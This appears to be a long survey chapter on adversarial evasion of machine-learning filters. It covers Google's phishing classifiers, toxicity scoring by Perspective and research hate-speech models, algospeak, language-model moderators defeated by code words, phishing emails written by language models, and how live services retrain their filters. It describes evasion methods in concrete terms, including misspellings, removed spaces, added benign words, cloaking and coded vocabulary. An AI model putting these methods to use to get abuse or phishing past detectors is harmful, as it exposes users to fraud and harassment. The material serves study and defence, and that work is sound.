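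Whittaker and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in these results. The labels came from Google's own blocklist, so a phishing page that nobody ever discovered counted as legitimate, and missing it did not lower the score. The figures, including the 91.9%, also leave out pages the system never classified. Between mid-April and mid-July it received 446 million links and skipped about 203 million of them because it limited how often it visited any one site. Many of these may have been harmless.

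### How long a page stays useful

A blocklist has to be fast as well as accurate. Whittaker and colleagues cite research from 2008 and 2009 in which phishing pages stayed active for about three days on average, and most lasted less than a day. On PhishTank, a public list, volunteers took a median of more than ten hours to verify a suspected page in March 2009 and more than fifty hours in June. Google's classifier took a median of 76 seconds.

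If a phishing page lasts a day and its visitors arrive evenly, a delay of ten hours leaves 42% of them unprotected, and a delay of 76 seconds leaves about 0.1%. The real share for a ten-hour delay is probably larger, since many people open an email soon after it arrives. However, Google started timing when the link reached its system, which might be some time after the first victim clicked on it.

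An outside comparison suggests that the classifier improved Google's blocklist. Sheng and colleagues tested tools that used the list, first in October 2008 and again in December, after Google had switched the classifier on. According to Whittaker and colleagues, the results suggest that coverage during the first two hours of an attack improved by 150%, and that the list included 97% of the test pages by the end of that period.

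The phisher can respond by *cloaking*, which means showing the phishing page to likely victims and a harmless page to everyone else, including a security company's automated browser. Whittaker and colleagues expected phishers to try this, but argued that it would only delay detection. The more people a page reaches, the more likely one of them is to report it, and a person can then add it to the list even if the automated browser was shown the harmless page.

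They also admitted that a blocklist always lags behind attackers. They aimed to make it complete and quick enough to "force phishers to operate at a loss", so Google's system combined retraining with an attempt to raise the attacker's costs. In a conference talk, Apruzzese (2022) cites a study by Adam Oest and colleagues that followed phishing attacks from beginning to end and found that most failed. He adds that phishers know this and carry on anyway.

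### A detector on the attacker's own computer

Google also put a phishing classifier inside its Chrome browser. It examines the page the victim actually sees, which makes cloaking less useful, and it can act before anybody has reported the page. But everyone who installs Chrome, including phishers, gets a copy of the classifier.

Draganovic and colleagues mention that Liang and colleagues cracked Google's page filter in 2016. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to send tens of thousands of emails to learn which words best helped spam pass a filter, and the mail service could notice those emails. An attacker with his own copy of the classifier can run tests in private with almost no effort.

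Google later added a neural network that classifies the page's image. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* reports that specially prepared pages could bypass this classifier completely while still looking right to a person. The paper also proposes two defences. Its result covers only the image classifier, though, and a page that fools it may still be on Google's blocklist.

### What got past a commercial detector

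These attacks show what a capable researcher can do, which may differ from what criminals do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to compare the two in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The title refers to a standard research method, which is to compute or estimate the gradient of a classifier's score. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the attacker slightly altered each part of the input, so he can use it to find the small changes that will help him most.

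Apruzzese and colleagues got the idea for their study from a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, where people from industry seemed untroubled by the many papers on attacks against it. Several of them said that "real attackers guess". The team first searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. They then asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector it was using.

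Draganovic and colleagues describe how one such commercial detector worked. It compared each page with the company's collection of genuine brand pages, using several neural networks, and found the brand that the page resembled most. If the page was identical to a genuine one, the system treated it as harmless. Otherwise its decision depended on the networks' confidence that the page imitated the brand:

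- High confidence: the system classed the page as phishing.
- Low confidence: it classed the page as harmless, perhaps the site of some unknown company.
- Anything in between: it put the page in a queue for a human analyst.

In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which then needed manual inspection. Later papers describe these pages as having evaded the detector, which is true in that it didn't block them by itself, but the company's analysts could still catch them. The number can't be converted into an error rate because the published account doesn't include the company's total for the month.

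The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They got through because they were new, not necessarily because anyone had designed them to exploit the detector. In their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that developers could not have predicted.

The researchers then examined a small part of the remainder and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Yuan, Hao and colleagues inspected the same pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) and found methods such as blurry logos and patterned backgrounds. Apruzzese and colleagues say these methods take little effort and are decades old. The methods resemble the coloured specks and wavy letters of the 2006 image spam.

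Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove whether phishers ever use gradients. Their sample comes from the analysts' queue, which receives only pages the detector is unsure about. A very successful attack would make the detector count the page as harmless, so the page would be missing from the sample. There is good evidence that simple tricks often work, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

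In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get them past detectors whose workings they couldn't see. The team that used the fewest test queries won, with 320, while the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by its number of queries, but the winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team was the first. A phisher whose page may last less than a day might prefer the quicker method.

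The third case, Facebook's spam detection system, shows why attacks developed in research may be hard to carry out in practice. The system had four layers, and the first ones stopped large-scale activity such as an attacker's repeated tests. Neural networks were most useful in the last layer, which few events reached. The system also delayed its response, so an attacker could not easily tell which action had triggered it. Lowd and Meek's attacks, by contrast, need a clear verdict on every test message.

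Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. They argue that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers can still be worth having, because such attackers are more common. That argument supports the priorities of filter operators, at least where attackers work in bulk.

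### Whether people believe the pages that get through

Draganovic and colleagues found 17 earlier user studies of phishing pages, none of which had used pages that got past a deployed machine-learning detector. They showed such pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, even experts in information technology, while most people easily recognised others as phishing. A security company had supplied hundreds of pages, but the researchers thought most were so poorly made that most people would become suspicious.

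Yuan and colleagues trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages with 4% false positives, then altered phishing pages in four ways until they evaded it. In two studies with 235 participants each, people judged screenshots of 15 pages. Three of the four kinds of altered page deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. People noticed the fourth kind, which had added spelling mistakes, more often, but they tended to overlook much larger visual changes, such as a different background.

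The need to deceive a person limits how a phisher can change a page, but those limits don't match what a program measures. A new background changes a large part of the image and does little to make the page less convincing, while a few wrong letters can alert the victim. A guarantee that covered every page within a certain number of changed pixels would therefore leave out many pages that people still believe.

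The participants also saw real phishing pages that had got past the commercial detector, and recognised these more often than they recognised ordinary ones. Evasion may have made the pages less convincing, or the phishers who made them may just have been careless. Since the researchers had told everyone to look for phishing, people would probably do worse in daily life. Those who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at spotting imitations of it, perhaps because they were overconfident. This matters because a phisher has most to gain from imitating a site that his victim uses.

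### Phishing written by language models

Spelling mistakes were among the clues that most helped people spot phishing, but a language model can write an email without them, and can write a different email for each recipient. The security-training company Phishing Tackle describes an experiment in which researchers from several German and French institutions built a system that started with only a person's email address. It searched the web for information about the person and used a language model to write a suitable message. The researchers sent messages to 7,700 people through a university's existing phishing-awareness programme. Personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

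The study compared personalised messages with generic ones, so it doesn't show that a model writes better phishing emails than a skilled person. A person could have looked up the same details, but at, say, ten minutes per recipient, 7,700 messages would have taken almost 1,300 hours, whereas the system would cost about $231. Clicks are also an incomplete measure of success, because someone who opens a page may not enter a password.

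Easily varied wording could weaken filters that rely on senders repeating themselves, as Hayes's pill spammers and the bank campaign in Google's data did. If every email is worded differently, a filter trained on yesterday's reports will find fewer familiar phrases in today's mail. It can still use the sender's record and the link, neither of which the model improves. It is harder to establish how much malicious email models now write than how well that email works, because a fluent message may not show whether a model wrote it.

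Defenders use language models too. *From ML to LLM* (2024) tested detectors on fake pages made by a program that inserts various signs of phishing into legitimate pages. The detection rates of three specialised systems dropped significantly. A detector based on a language model that can also interpret images was more robust, but still missed some of the pages. The model's general knowledge of what a login page should look like may have helped it with unfamiliar pages.

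Tests on artificial pages need checking against real ones. Ji and colleagues (2024) ran six detectors that rely on visual similarity on more than 450,000 real phishing sites. The detectors performed 20.7% worse than on the smaller collections their designers had assembled. The researchers also made over 7,000 altered pages using 14 kinds of visible change. Detectors that identify a brand by its logo were especially vulnerable. Neither study ran a comparable test on the language-model detector, so its advantage may shrink in real use.

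### When one account pays for the whole campaign

Raising the cost of sending email works well against a sender who earns little from each message. Suppose each email costs three cents, a spammer makes $10 per sale, and a phisher makes $1,000 per stolen account. The spammer breaks even at 3 sales per 1,000 emails, and the phisher at 3 accounts per 100,000. If better filtering makes each email ten times as expensive, the spammer needs 3 sales per 100 emails and will probably give up, but the phisher needs only 3 accounts per 10,000, which may still be realistic.

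The $1,000 is invented, but old estimates suggest that the sums can be large. Whittaker and colleagues cite estimates that phishers stole $1.7 billion in 2008 and that about 20,000 new phishing sites appeared each month in the second half of that year. Together these would give roughly $7,000 per site, but both numbers are rough, and a few sites may have taken most of the money.

A single phishing victim can be worth far more to an attacker than a sale is to a spammer. If an employee's account would let an attacker redirect a $50,000 payment, spending $500 to deceive that employee is profitable on average when the chance of success is above 1%. Personal filters were fairly safe from spammers because a sale to one person wasn't worth the work of learning that person's filter. This protection doesn't extend to someone whose account is valuable enough to justify the work.

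A phishing attack aimed at one person also avoids many of the defences that hinder bulk phishing. To protect users' privacy, Google's system took a link from Gmail spam only after several people had received it, so it would never take a link sent to just one person. Whittaker and colleagues recognised that phishers could exploit this. The page might also never be reported, because the only person who could report it may be the person it deceived.

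In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They had to build a special system to get around the cloaking on the linked pages. The emails were collected only because recipients had recognised and reported them, so the collection would be missing messages that fooled every recipient, which would have done the most harm.

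A check on the victim's own computer can examine a page that nobody else has seen. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) presents a browser extension that does this with a small language model, which reads the page's source code and sends nothing to a server. The extension avoids the delay of a blocklist and can protect someone who is the only target of an attack. It has the same drawback as Chrome's classifier, because an attacker who wants one valuable account can install the extension and revise his page until it passes before he sends any email.

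## Abusive comments and toxicity filters

Someone who wants to insult a stranger under a news article has far more choice in what to write than a phisher, because he only needs to hurt or frighten the reader, and he can do that in many ways. Most abusers also earn nothing from their comments, so a loss of profit gives them no reason to stop.

Large websites receive more comments than their staff can read, and many use *toxicity filters*, which score each comment for rudeness or abuse. The best known is Perspective, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in February 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak at 500 million requests a day. Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers customers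 no direct help in moving to another one.

### How Perspective scores a comment

According to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), the developers of Perspective's first version took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion. They then trained a model to predict these ratings from the text and give every new comment a score between 0 and 1.

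Each website decides what to do with the score. The New York Times planned to use it to flag comments for its human moderators, and a site could also show commenters their score as they typed.

The share of comments scoring 0.9 that are toxic depends on how common toxic comments are on the site. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Graham likewise assumed that half of messages were spam when he left the first term out of his formula. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate for Jigsaw's collection, which means odds of 9 to 1. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47. That is a probability of 32%, so about two in three comments with that score would be harmless.

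The model also receives only the text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what the other person said first. Hartmann and colleagues add that it scored only the first 501 characters, which the published documentation didn't mention. If a website submitted whole comments, an abuser could have avoided detection by putting the insult after a few harmless sentences.

### Misspelled insults

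Hosseini and colleagues tested Perspective within weeks of its launch, using nine toxic phrases from its demonstration website. They put a dot inside an insulting word, spaced out its letters, doubled a letter or swapped two. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered one phrase's score from 86% to 2%.

Not every misspelling worked this well. Most random or misspelled words got a score of 34%, and the model still detected some toxic phrases after random changes, so the attacker had to try a few versions and check the scores. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so abusers could share lists of effective ones.

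The researchers also added "not" to the same phrases to look for false positives. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" still scored 84%, compared with 91% for the insult, and none of the nine negated phrases scored below 65%. This error is of little use to an abuser, but a filter that makes it may flag a person who is defending someone.

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, found that Perspective still scored negated insults as toxic. They propose splitting a comment into segments, replacing the score s of a negated insult with 1 − s, and averaging the segment scores, weighted by length. In their example, the score for "not an idiot" falls from 0.932 to 0.068. The averaging could create a new weakness, however, because a long harmless passage would dilute a short insult, much as good words dilute a sales pitch.

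### Seven models and six attacks

Hosseini and colleagues tested only nine phrases and chose the changes by hand. In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues automated the attack and tried it on seven hate-speech models from earlier research. Two of the models processed short sequences of characters and were trained on Wikipedia discussions containing 13,590 personal attacks and 102,274 ordinary comments. The other five processed words and were trained on collections of between about 2,400 and 25,000 tweets.

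Even without an attacker, the models did badly on text unlike their training data. One network had an F1 score of 0.83 on tweets like those it was trained on, but 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments. Different models trained on the same data performed similarly, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model.

Four of the six attacks altered words or spacing by swapping two letters in the middle of words, replacing letters with numbers, splitting words with a space, or removing all spaces. The other two added 10 to 50 harmless words, one using common English words and the other using words common in the non-hateful training comments. The table shows F1 scores for the hateful class under three of the attacks. Each pair gives the score under attack, then the score after retraining on altered copies of the training data.

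| Model and training data | No attack | Swapped letters | Spaces removed | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.75 | 0.47, 0.67 |
| Neural network on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.48, 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU on words, hateful or other tweets | 0.43 | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.27 |
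| CNN+GRU on words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27, 0.67 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU on words, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.14, 0.64 |
| LSTM on words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40, 0.66 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.15, 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on words, hateful, offensive or neither | 0.50 | 0.30, 0.42 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.45, 0.30 |

(CNN+GRU and LSTM are kinds of neural network.)

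Retraining repaired most of the damage from swapped letters and added words. But the same programs produced the alterations for training and testing, so an abuser who switched to a new kind of alteration might do better. In the last row, added words did little harm, but retraining on them did more. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to lopsided data, since most tweets in that collection were offensive but not hateful.

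No amount of retraining helped the word models handle missing spaces. Comments such as "theyareallstupid" and "thankyouforyourhelp" each become a single unknown token, so a filter that works with whole words has to treat them alike. A character model can still find "stupid" in the string. Its operator can also delete every space from the training data and incoming comments. This makes the attack pointless, and it lowered these two models' scores by at most 0.03.

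Finally, the researchers removed the spaces and added one word, "love". The scores of all five word models fell to 0.01 or less, and those of the character models fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that people can still read the result, which seems fair for a short insult but less so for a paragraph.

### What later versions repaired

Gröndahl and colleagues also gave Perspective the misspelled phrases from 2017 again, and then their own version with "love". Four of the nine phrases show the range of results:

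| Phrase | Original, 2017 | Misspelled, 2017 | Same misspelling, 2018 | No spaces and "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| It's stupid and wrong | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

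Perspective had clearly improved at scoring the published misspellings, but a new trick lowered the toxicity scores of all nine phrases to below 0.40, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic".

Jigsaw later built a model that reads text byte by byte and needs no fixed vocabulary, for the same reason that Google built RETVec for Gmail. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested it in *A New Generation of Perspective API* by replacing up to half of the letters in English comments with look-alikes such as "@" or "4". The new model did better than the older Perspective and two other models at every level of replacement, but all of them got worse as more letters were replaced. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters disguised, the new model regained its original accuracy and ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 86% of the time.

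This model went into service in December 2021 for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages kept their old models, which Jigsaw planned to replace later. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found troubling weaknesses in several categories of toxic text.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, so it is hard to say more about which repairs worked. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored a well-known set of texts with a later version. About 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Unannounced changes are a nuisance for researchers, but they also make it harder for abusers to rely on misspellings that got past the filter before.

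### Harmless comments with high scores

A site could catch more disguised abuse by lowering its threshold, but Perspective already gave high scores to many comments that weren't abusive. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a common swear word, the score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82, and the score for "I am so tired" rose from 0.06 to 0.85. Four of the research models classed between 60% and 77% of merely offensive tweets as hateful. A fifth model did much better, but only because over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary and it associated unknown words with harmless text.

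Early versions of Perspective also scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments containing words for race, religion or gender were toxic. The labels were mostly correct, but the model learned to treat the words as evidence of toxicity. In a filter that adds up word weights, a word that occurs in 2% of toxic comments and 0.2% of the others gets a weight of +2.30, no matter who uses it.

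Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and list several groups whose ordinary speech it flags too often. They include speakers of African-American English, people writing about LGBTQIA+ subjects, and people using reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. The same sentence can contain a slur used in either a reclaimed or a hostile way, so a filter without information about the speaker can't distinguish the two. Perspective also missed much of the hate directed at such groups. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

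Some of this may come from the people who rated the training comments, but outsiders can't check because Jigsaw didn't publish who they were. Jigsaw did disclose the problem with identity words and held a public competition to fix it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. For some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the byte-level model was still no better than chance at ranking toxic sentences without the word above harmless sentences with it.

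### Words that the audience learns

People who expect a filter to flag their posts wrongly may avoid the words it reacts to. TikTok users, for example, write "unalive" for suicide or death. This vocabulary is called *algospeak*. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, point out that algospeak is meant to keep out only the machine, whereas secret languages usually keep out other people. They cite interviews in which Ella Steen and colleagues collected 70 examples from TikTok creators.

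Some algospeak only disguises a word's spelling, but a program can't recover the original word from the letters of a code word like "unalive". *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 videos selected as potentially harmful that teenagers might see on Douyin and Kwai, two short-video apps. It found 13 types of coded term, which appeared in at least 11.05% of the videos, or about 194. Because of how the videos were selected, the share doesn't show how common coded terms are in ordinary videos.

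A spammer writes to strangers, who have to understand him at first sight. In an online community, readers meet the same code word again and again and work out its meaning from context. Fillies and colleagues express this as a trade-off. If d is the amount of disguise, the writer wants to maximise

share of readers who understand × chance of passing the filter = U(d) × [1 − D(d)]

where D(d) is the chance that the filter detects the message. U falls as d rises, along an S-shaped curve:

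U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here α is the steepness of the fall, and β is the amount of disguise at which half the readers can no longer understand the comment. As readers learn the code, β rises.

As an invented example, let D have the same shape, with α = 2 for both curves, and suppose the filter starts missing most messages at d = 3. If half the readers are lost at β = 2, the writer's best choice is d = 2.5, but his message gets past the filter and is understood only 7% of the time. Once readers have learned the code and β has risen to 4, his best choice is d = 3.5, and he succeeds 53% of the time. If the operator then retrains the filter so that it starts missing most messages only at d = 5, his success rate falls back to 7%.

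Words keep acquiring new abusive meanings, so the set of texts an abuser can use grows even if the filter stays the same. A defender who lists possible substitutions in advance can include the synonyms in today's dictionaries, but not a word that will acquire an abusive meaning next month.

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same cycle in videos that encourage eating disorders. Platforms ban specific terms, users invent replacements, and some of the meaning moves into images and sound, which a text filter can't read. Hateful videos can also stay online without coded language. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked hateful videos that shared soundtracks on TikTok and found that few disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the audio or text. The study links this to TikTok's reliance on users to report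 such videos.

### Who else disguises their words

Many people who use algospeak don't intend to abuse anyone. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports that users worry about words such as "lesbian" or "dead" and write, for example, "le$bean" for "lesbian". These reports don't show how TikTok's software treats such words, but the fear alone changes how users write. People describing an illness or abuse they have suffered have the same reason to choose milder words. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) mentions Chinese activists who replace censored words with others that sound the same.

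*Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) discusses Black creators who use algospeak to avoid *shadowbanning*, in which a platform shows their videos to fewer people without telling the creators. TikTok's fund for creators paid only those with enough followers and views, so a creator could lose income as well as an audience if a filter wrongly suppressed their videos.

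This weakens an argument that worked well for email, where Graham could treat "V1agra" as a sign of spam because hardly anyone but spammers wrote it that way. If 10% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail contain disguised words, finding one adds 4.61 to the log-odds of spam. If 10% of abusive posts and 8% of ordinary ones contain them, finding one adds only 0.22 to the log-odds of abuse. A platform that penalized disguised words would mostly punish people trying to avoid another false positive.

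### Language models as moderators

A large language model is trained on far more slang than any list of banned words contains, so it might be better at detecting coded abuse. There is little evidence on this from 2025 and 2026. Fillies and colleagues ran the most relevant test, but they used false claims about COVID-19, which are easier to label than abuse.

The study began with 20 false statements that GPT-4o recognised as misinformation. GPT-4o picked the six words that mattered most in each statement. A researcher then replaced one to five of these words, using seven kinds of disguise, which gave 700 altered statements. Seven models judged them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast.

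Respelling words with numbers or symbols had little effect. The researchers estimated that six of the seven models would still catch most statements with all five words respelled. This fits the results for text-message spam in *SpaLLM-Guard*. Code words were much more effective. Depending on the model, about 1.7 to 3.7 code words were enough to get half of the statements through.

Fillies and colleagues also asked the models to restore the original words, as a stand-in for human understanding. GPT-4o-mini could restore a single code word only 40% of the time. No people took part, so the test can't show how many readers would have understood. A statement with five replaced words may no longer mean anything to most readers, in which case letting it through is not much of a mistake. The substitutions were also invented for the experiment. A real code word that millions of people know, such as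 "unalive", is probably in the models' training data, so models should do better on it than on a word from last week. The seven models tested are also no longer the newest.

Hartmann and colleagues note that moderation models such as Llama Guard take their definition of abuse from written instructions. This gives them a practical advantage, because an operator who hears of a new code word can add it to the instructions the same day, without retraining the model. But someone still has to notice the word first, and the filter's behaviour depends on whoever writes the instructions. OpenAI's free moderation service instead has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it, much as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

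### Abusers who aren't paid

A charge of three cents per message would ruin most spammers but would hardly bother someone who posts ten insults a day. Such people post in their spare time and may enjoy it. Cutting off payments from the platform wouldn't affect them either, though it would affect the creators who earn a living there.

An abuser needs an account and may care about losing it. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users after several of their comments fail the filter. If one misspelling in five gets through, a site that blocks an account after three failures would stop about half of the abusers (0.8³ = 51%) before they found one that worked. The rule is less effective if abusers can practise elsewhere, and Perspective's demonstration website let anybody test phrases without risking an account. A determined abuser could also train a similar filter on the roughly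 two million comments Jigsaw used for a public competition. People who share a code word may not need to test anything.

Human reviewers can look at the conversation around a comment, learn new codes from it, and tell a reclaimed slur from an attack. Google advised against fully automated moderation with Perspective because "the models make too many errors" (quoted by Alexiou and Mertoguno). Yet platforms have been cutting human moderators' jobs since 2024. LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'* interviews one of 400 moderators who lost their jobs in London in December 2025. She had helped to train the company's AI systems and thought they were "clearly not ready" to replace people. This is one former employee's view, and she was talking mainly about video.

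Detection also achieves little if the platform doesn't act on it. Meta relaxed its moderation rules in January 2025. Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* covers a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Violent threats quadrupled from the six months before the change to the six months after, and harassment more than doubled. Meta replied that hateful conduct had not become more common on its platforms during 2025. Both claims could be true, because abuse of 100 politicians is a tiny part of what people post on Facebook. The comparison also can't separate the effect of Meta's decision from that of a new president taking office the same month.

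## Retraining filters in live services

Retraining repaired most of the damage in the experiments on padded spam and misspelled insults. But the researchers already had labelled examples of each attack, and no users were relying on the filters while they were retrained. A live service has to notice a new attack, label some examples, train a new model and release it while the attacker keeps sending messages.

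### Where the labels come from

Users supply many of the labels. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that protected Facebook from spam, phishing and fraud. Its explicit feedback came from users who marked a message as spam or reported someone, and its implicit feedback from users who deleted a post or rejected a friend request. Both kinds arrive only after the message has reached somebody. Attackers can also file false reports, so Facebook took each reporter's reputation into account and used rate limits.

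Some services also set up *trap addresses*, email accounts that nobody uses for real correspondence, and advertise them where spammers will find them. Nobody else has a reason to write to these addresses, so the service can label whatever arrives as spam. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, mentions that the filtering company BrightMail got a continuous supply of spam this way. The traps miss phishing sent only to chosen victims. Filters also need legitimate mail for training, which the traps don't supply and people are reluctant to share.

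Human reviewers can label the doubtful cases, but they are slow. Google now uses a language model for some of this work. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. If the number of reports stayed about the same, Google previously reviewed at most one in a thousand.

A filter's own decisions distort the labels as well. If it blocks a friend request, the recipient can't accept or reject it, so nobody learns whether the block was right. To find out, Facebook left a small *holdout* group unprotected by a given rule. Its engineers could then check how often people in that group rejected the requests that the classifier labelled unwanted. The drawback was that these people received the spam.

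### What a fixed test set leaves out

Researchers often test filters on a fixed collection of labelled messages. Fawcett argued that such tests leave out much of what makes filtering hard in a working email account.

The proportion of spam changes over time. In one man's mail, it ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. One spam Graham printed scored 2.23, just above his threshold of 2.20, assuming half of all messages are spam. If his filter had used the actual proportion, the message would have scored 4.43 on a day with 90% spam, but only 1.48 on a day with 32%, and would have got through. A large service combines many people's mail, so its proportion probably varies less from day to day.

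The proportion of spam also affects which of two filters is better, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Fawcett assumed that blocking a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as delivering a spam message. Suppose a lenient filter misses 10% of spam and blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, while a strict one misses 2% and blocks 1%. The table counts each missed spam message as 1 and each blocked legitimate message as 10.

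| Proportion of spam | Harm per 1,000 messages, lenient filter | Harm per 1,000 messages, strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 38.8 | 74.4 |
| 90% | 91.0 | 28.0 |

A researcher whose test set was 90% spam would choose the strict filter, which is the wrong one for a user whose mail is 32% spam. The factor of ten is also a guess. Only the user knows how bad it would be to lose a message, so Fawcett wanted users to be able to set the factor themselves.

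The content of spam changes too. Fawcett tracked words through an archive of spam from 2002. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in week 18, during a wave of emails asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank. "Christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, spammers sent many advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and within months few of the words specific to that campaign were still good evidence of spam. An operator can keep up by training only on recent mail, but a filter trained on the last three months would have to relearn Christmas spam every year.

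Those changes would happen even if spammers ignored the filter, but spammers also rewrite their messages to get past it. Fawcett suggested that defenders could hide how their filters work, deceive attackers, or release updates faster.

### How much gets through before an update

The damage from a new attack depends on how well the updated filter works and how long the update takes. If an attacker sends r messages an hour for D hours, and the service updates its filter after T hours, then

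messages delivered = r × [a × T + b × (D − T)]

where a is the share of the attacker's messages that the old filter lets through, and b is the share that the updated one lets through.

Suppose a spammer sends 50,000 messages an hour for 24 hours. The old filter lets 80% of them through and the updated filter 5%.

| Time until update | Delivered before update | Delivered after update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
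| 1 hour | 40,000 | 57,500 | 97,500 |
| 12 hours | 480,000 | 30,000 | 510,000 |

The slower response lets through more than five times as much spam. Using the extra eleven hours to build a perfect filter would hardly help, because 480,000 messages would already have reached their recipients. The one-hour update would still let through fewer messages even if it missed 38% of the later ones.

Stein and colleagues make the same argument about false positives. They prefer a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rates apply to the affected users, that means 20 false positives instead of 1,000.

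A spammer who knows about the delay can send faster. If he sends all 1.2 million messages in the first hour, 960,000 get through whether the update takes one hour or twelve. Fast updates therefore work best with limits on how much anyone can send.

### Facebook's Immune System

In March 2011 Facebook's system checked 25 billion user actions a day, and up to 650,000 a second. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, a team of 30 people oversaw it, but it could act without their prior approval.

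Stein and colleagues divide the contest with an attacker into four phases:

- *Attack*: the attacker has started, and the service hasn't noticed.
- *Detect*: the service has noticed but is still preparing its response.
- *Defense*: the response works, and the attacker hasn't realised it.
- *Mutate*: the attacker has realised it and is looking for a way round.

The attacker has the advantage during the Attack and Detect phases, so Facebook tried to shorten them. It tried to lengthen the Defense and Mutate phases until the attack was no longer profitable.

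To shorten Detect, the engineers had to change how they released updates. Previously, they had to write each new feature into the service's code, review it, test it and send it to thousands of machines. They therefore created a small programming language, FXL, for defining new features by combining existing ones. For example, one short expression finds the worst spam score among all the domains a message links to. The classifiers, which used several standard methods including naive Bayes, could load new features and models without restarting.

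A separate policy engine turned the classifiers' scores into actions. In one published example, a message goes to the spam folder if it contains a link and scores above 0.41 on a classifier called "fakers" and above 0.74 on another for bad links. Other rules could block an action, disable an account or prompt the user to prove their identity.

The system also kept records of recent activity, which it updated at three speeds. Simple counts, such as how often users posted a link in the past hour, took 10 to 15 milliseconds to update. More complex calculations about links and internet addresses took 5 to 10 seconds. Features that required a whole day's data, such as the number of different people who posted a link, took up to a day. A burst of posts with the same link could therefore raise those posts' scores before anyone retrained a model.

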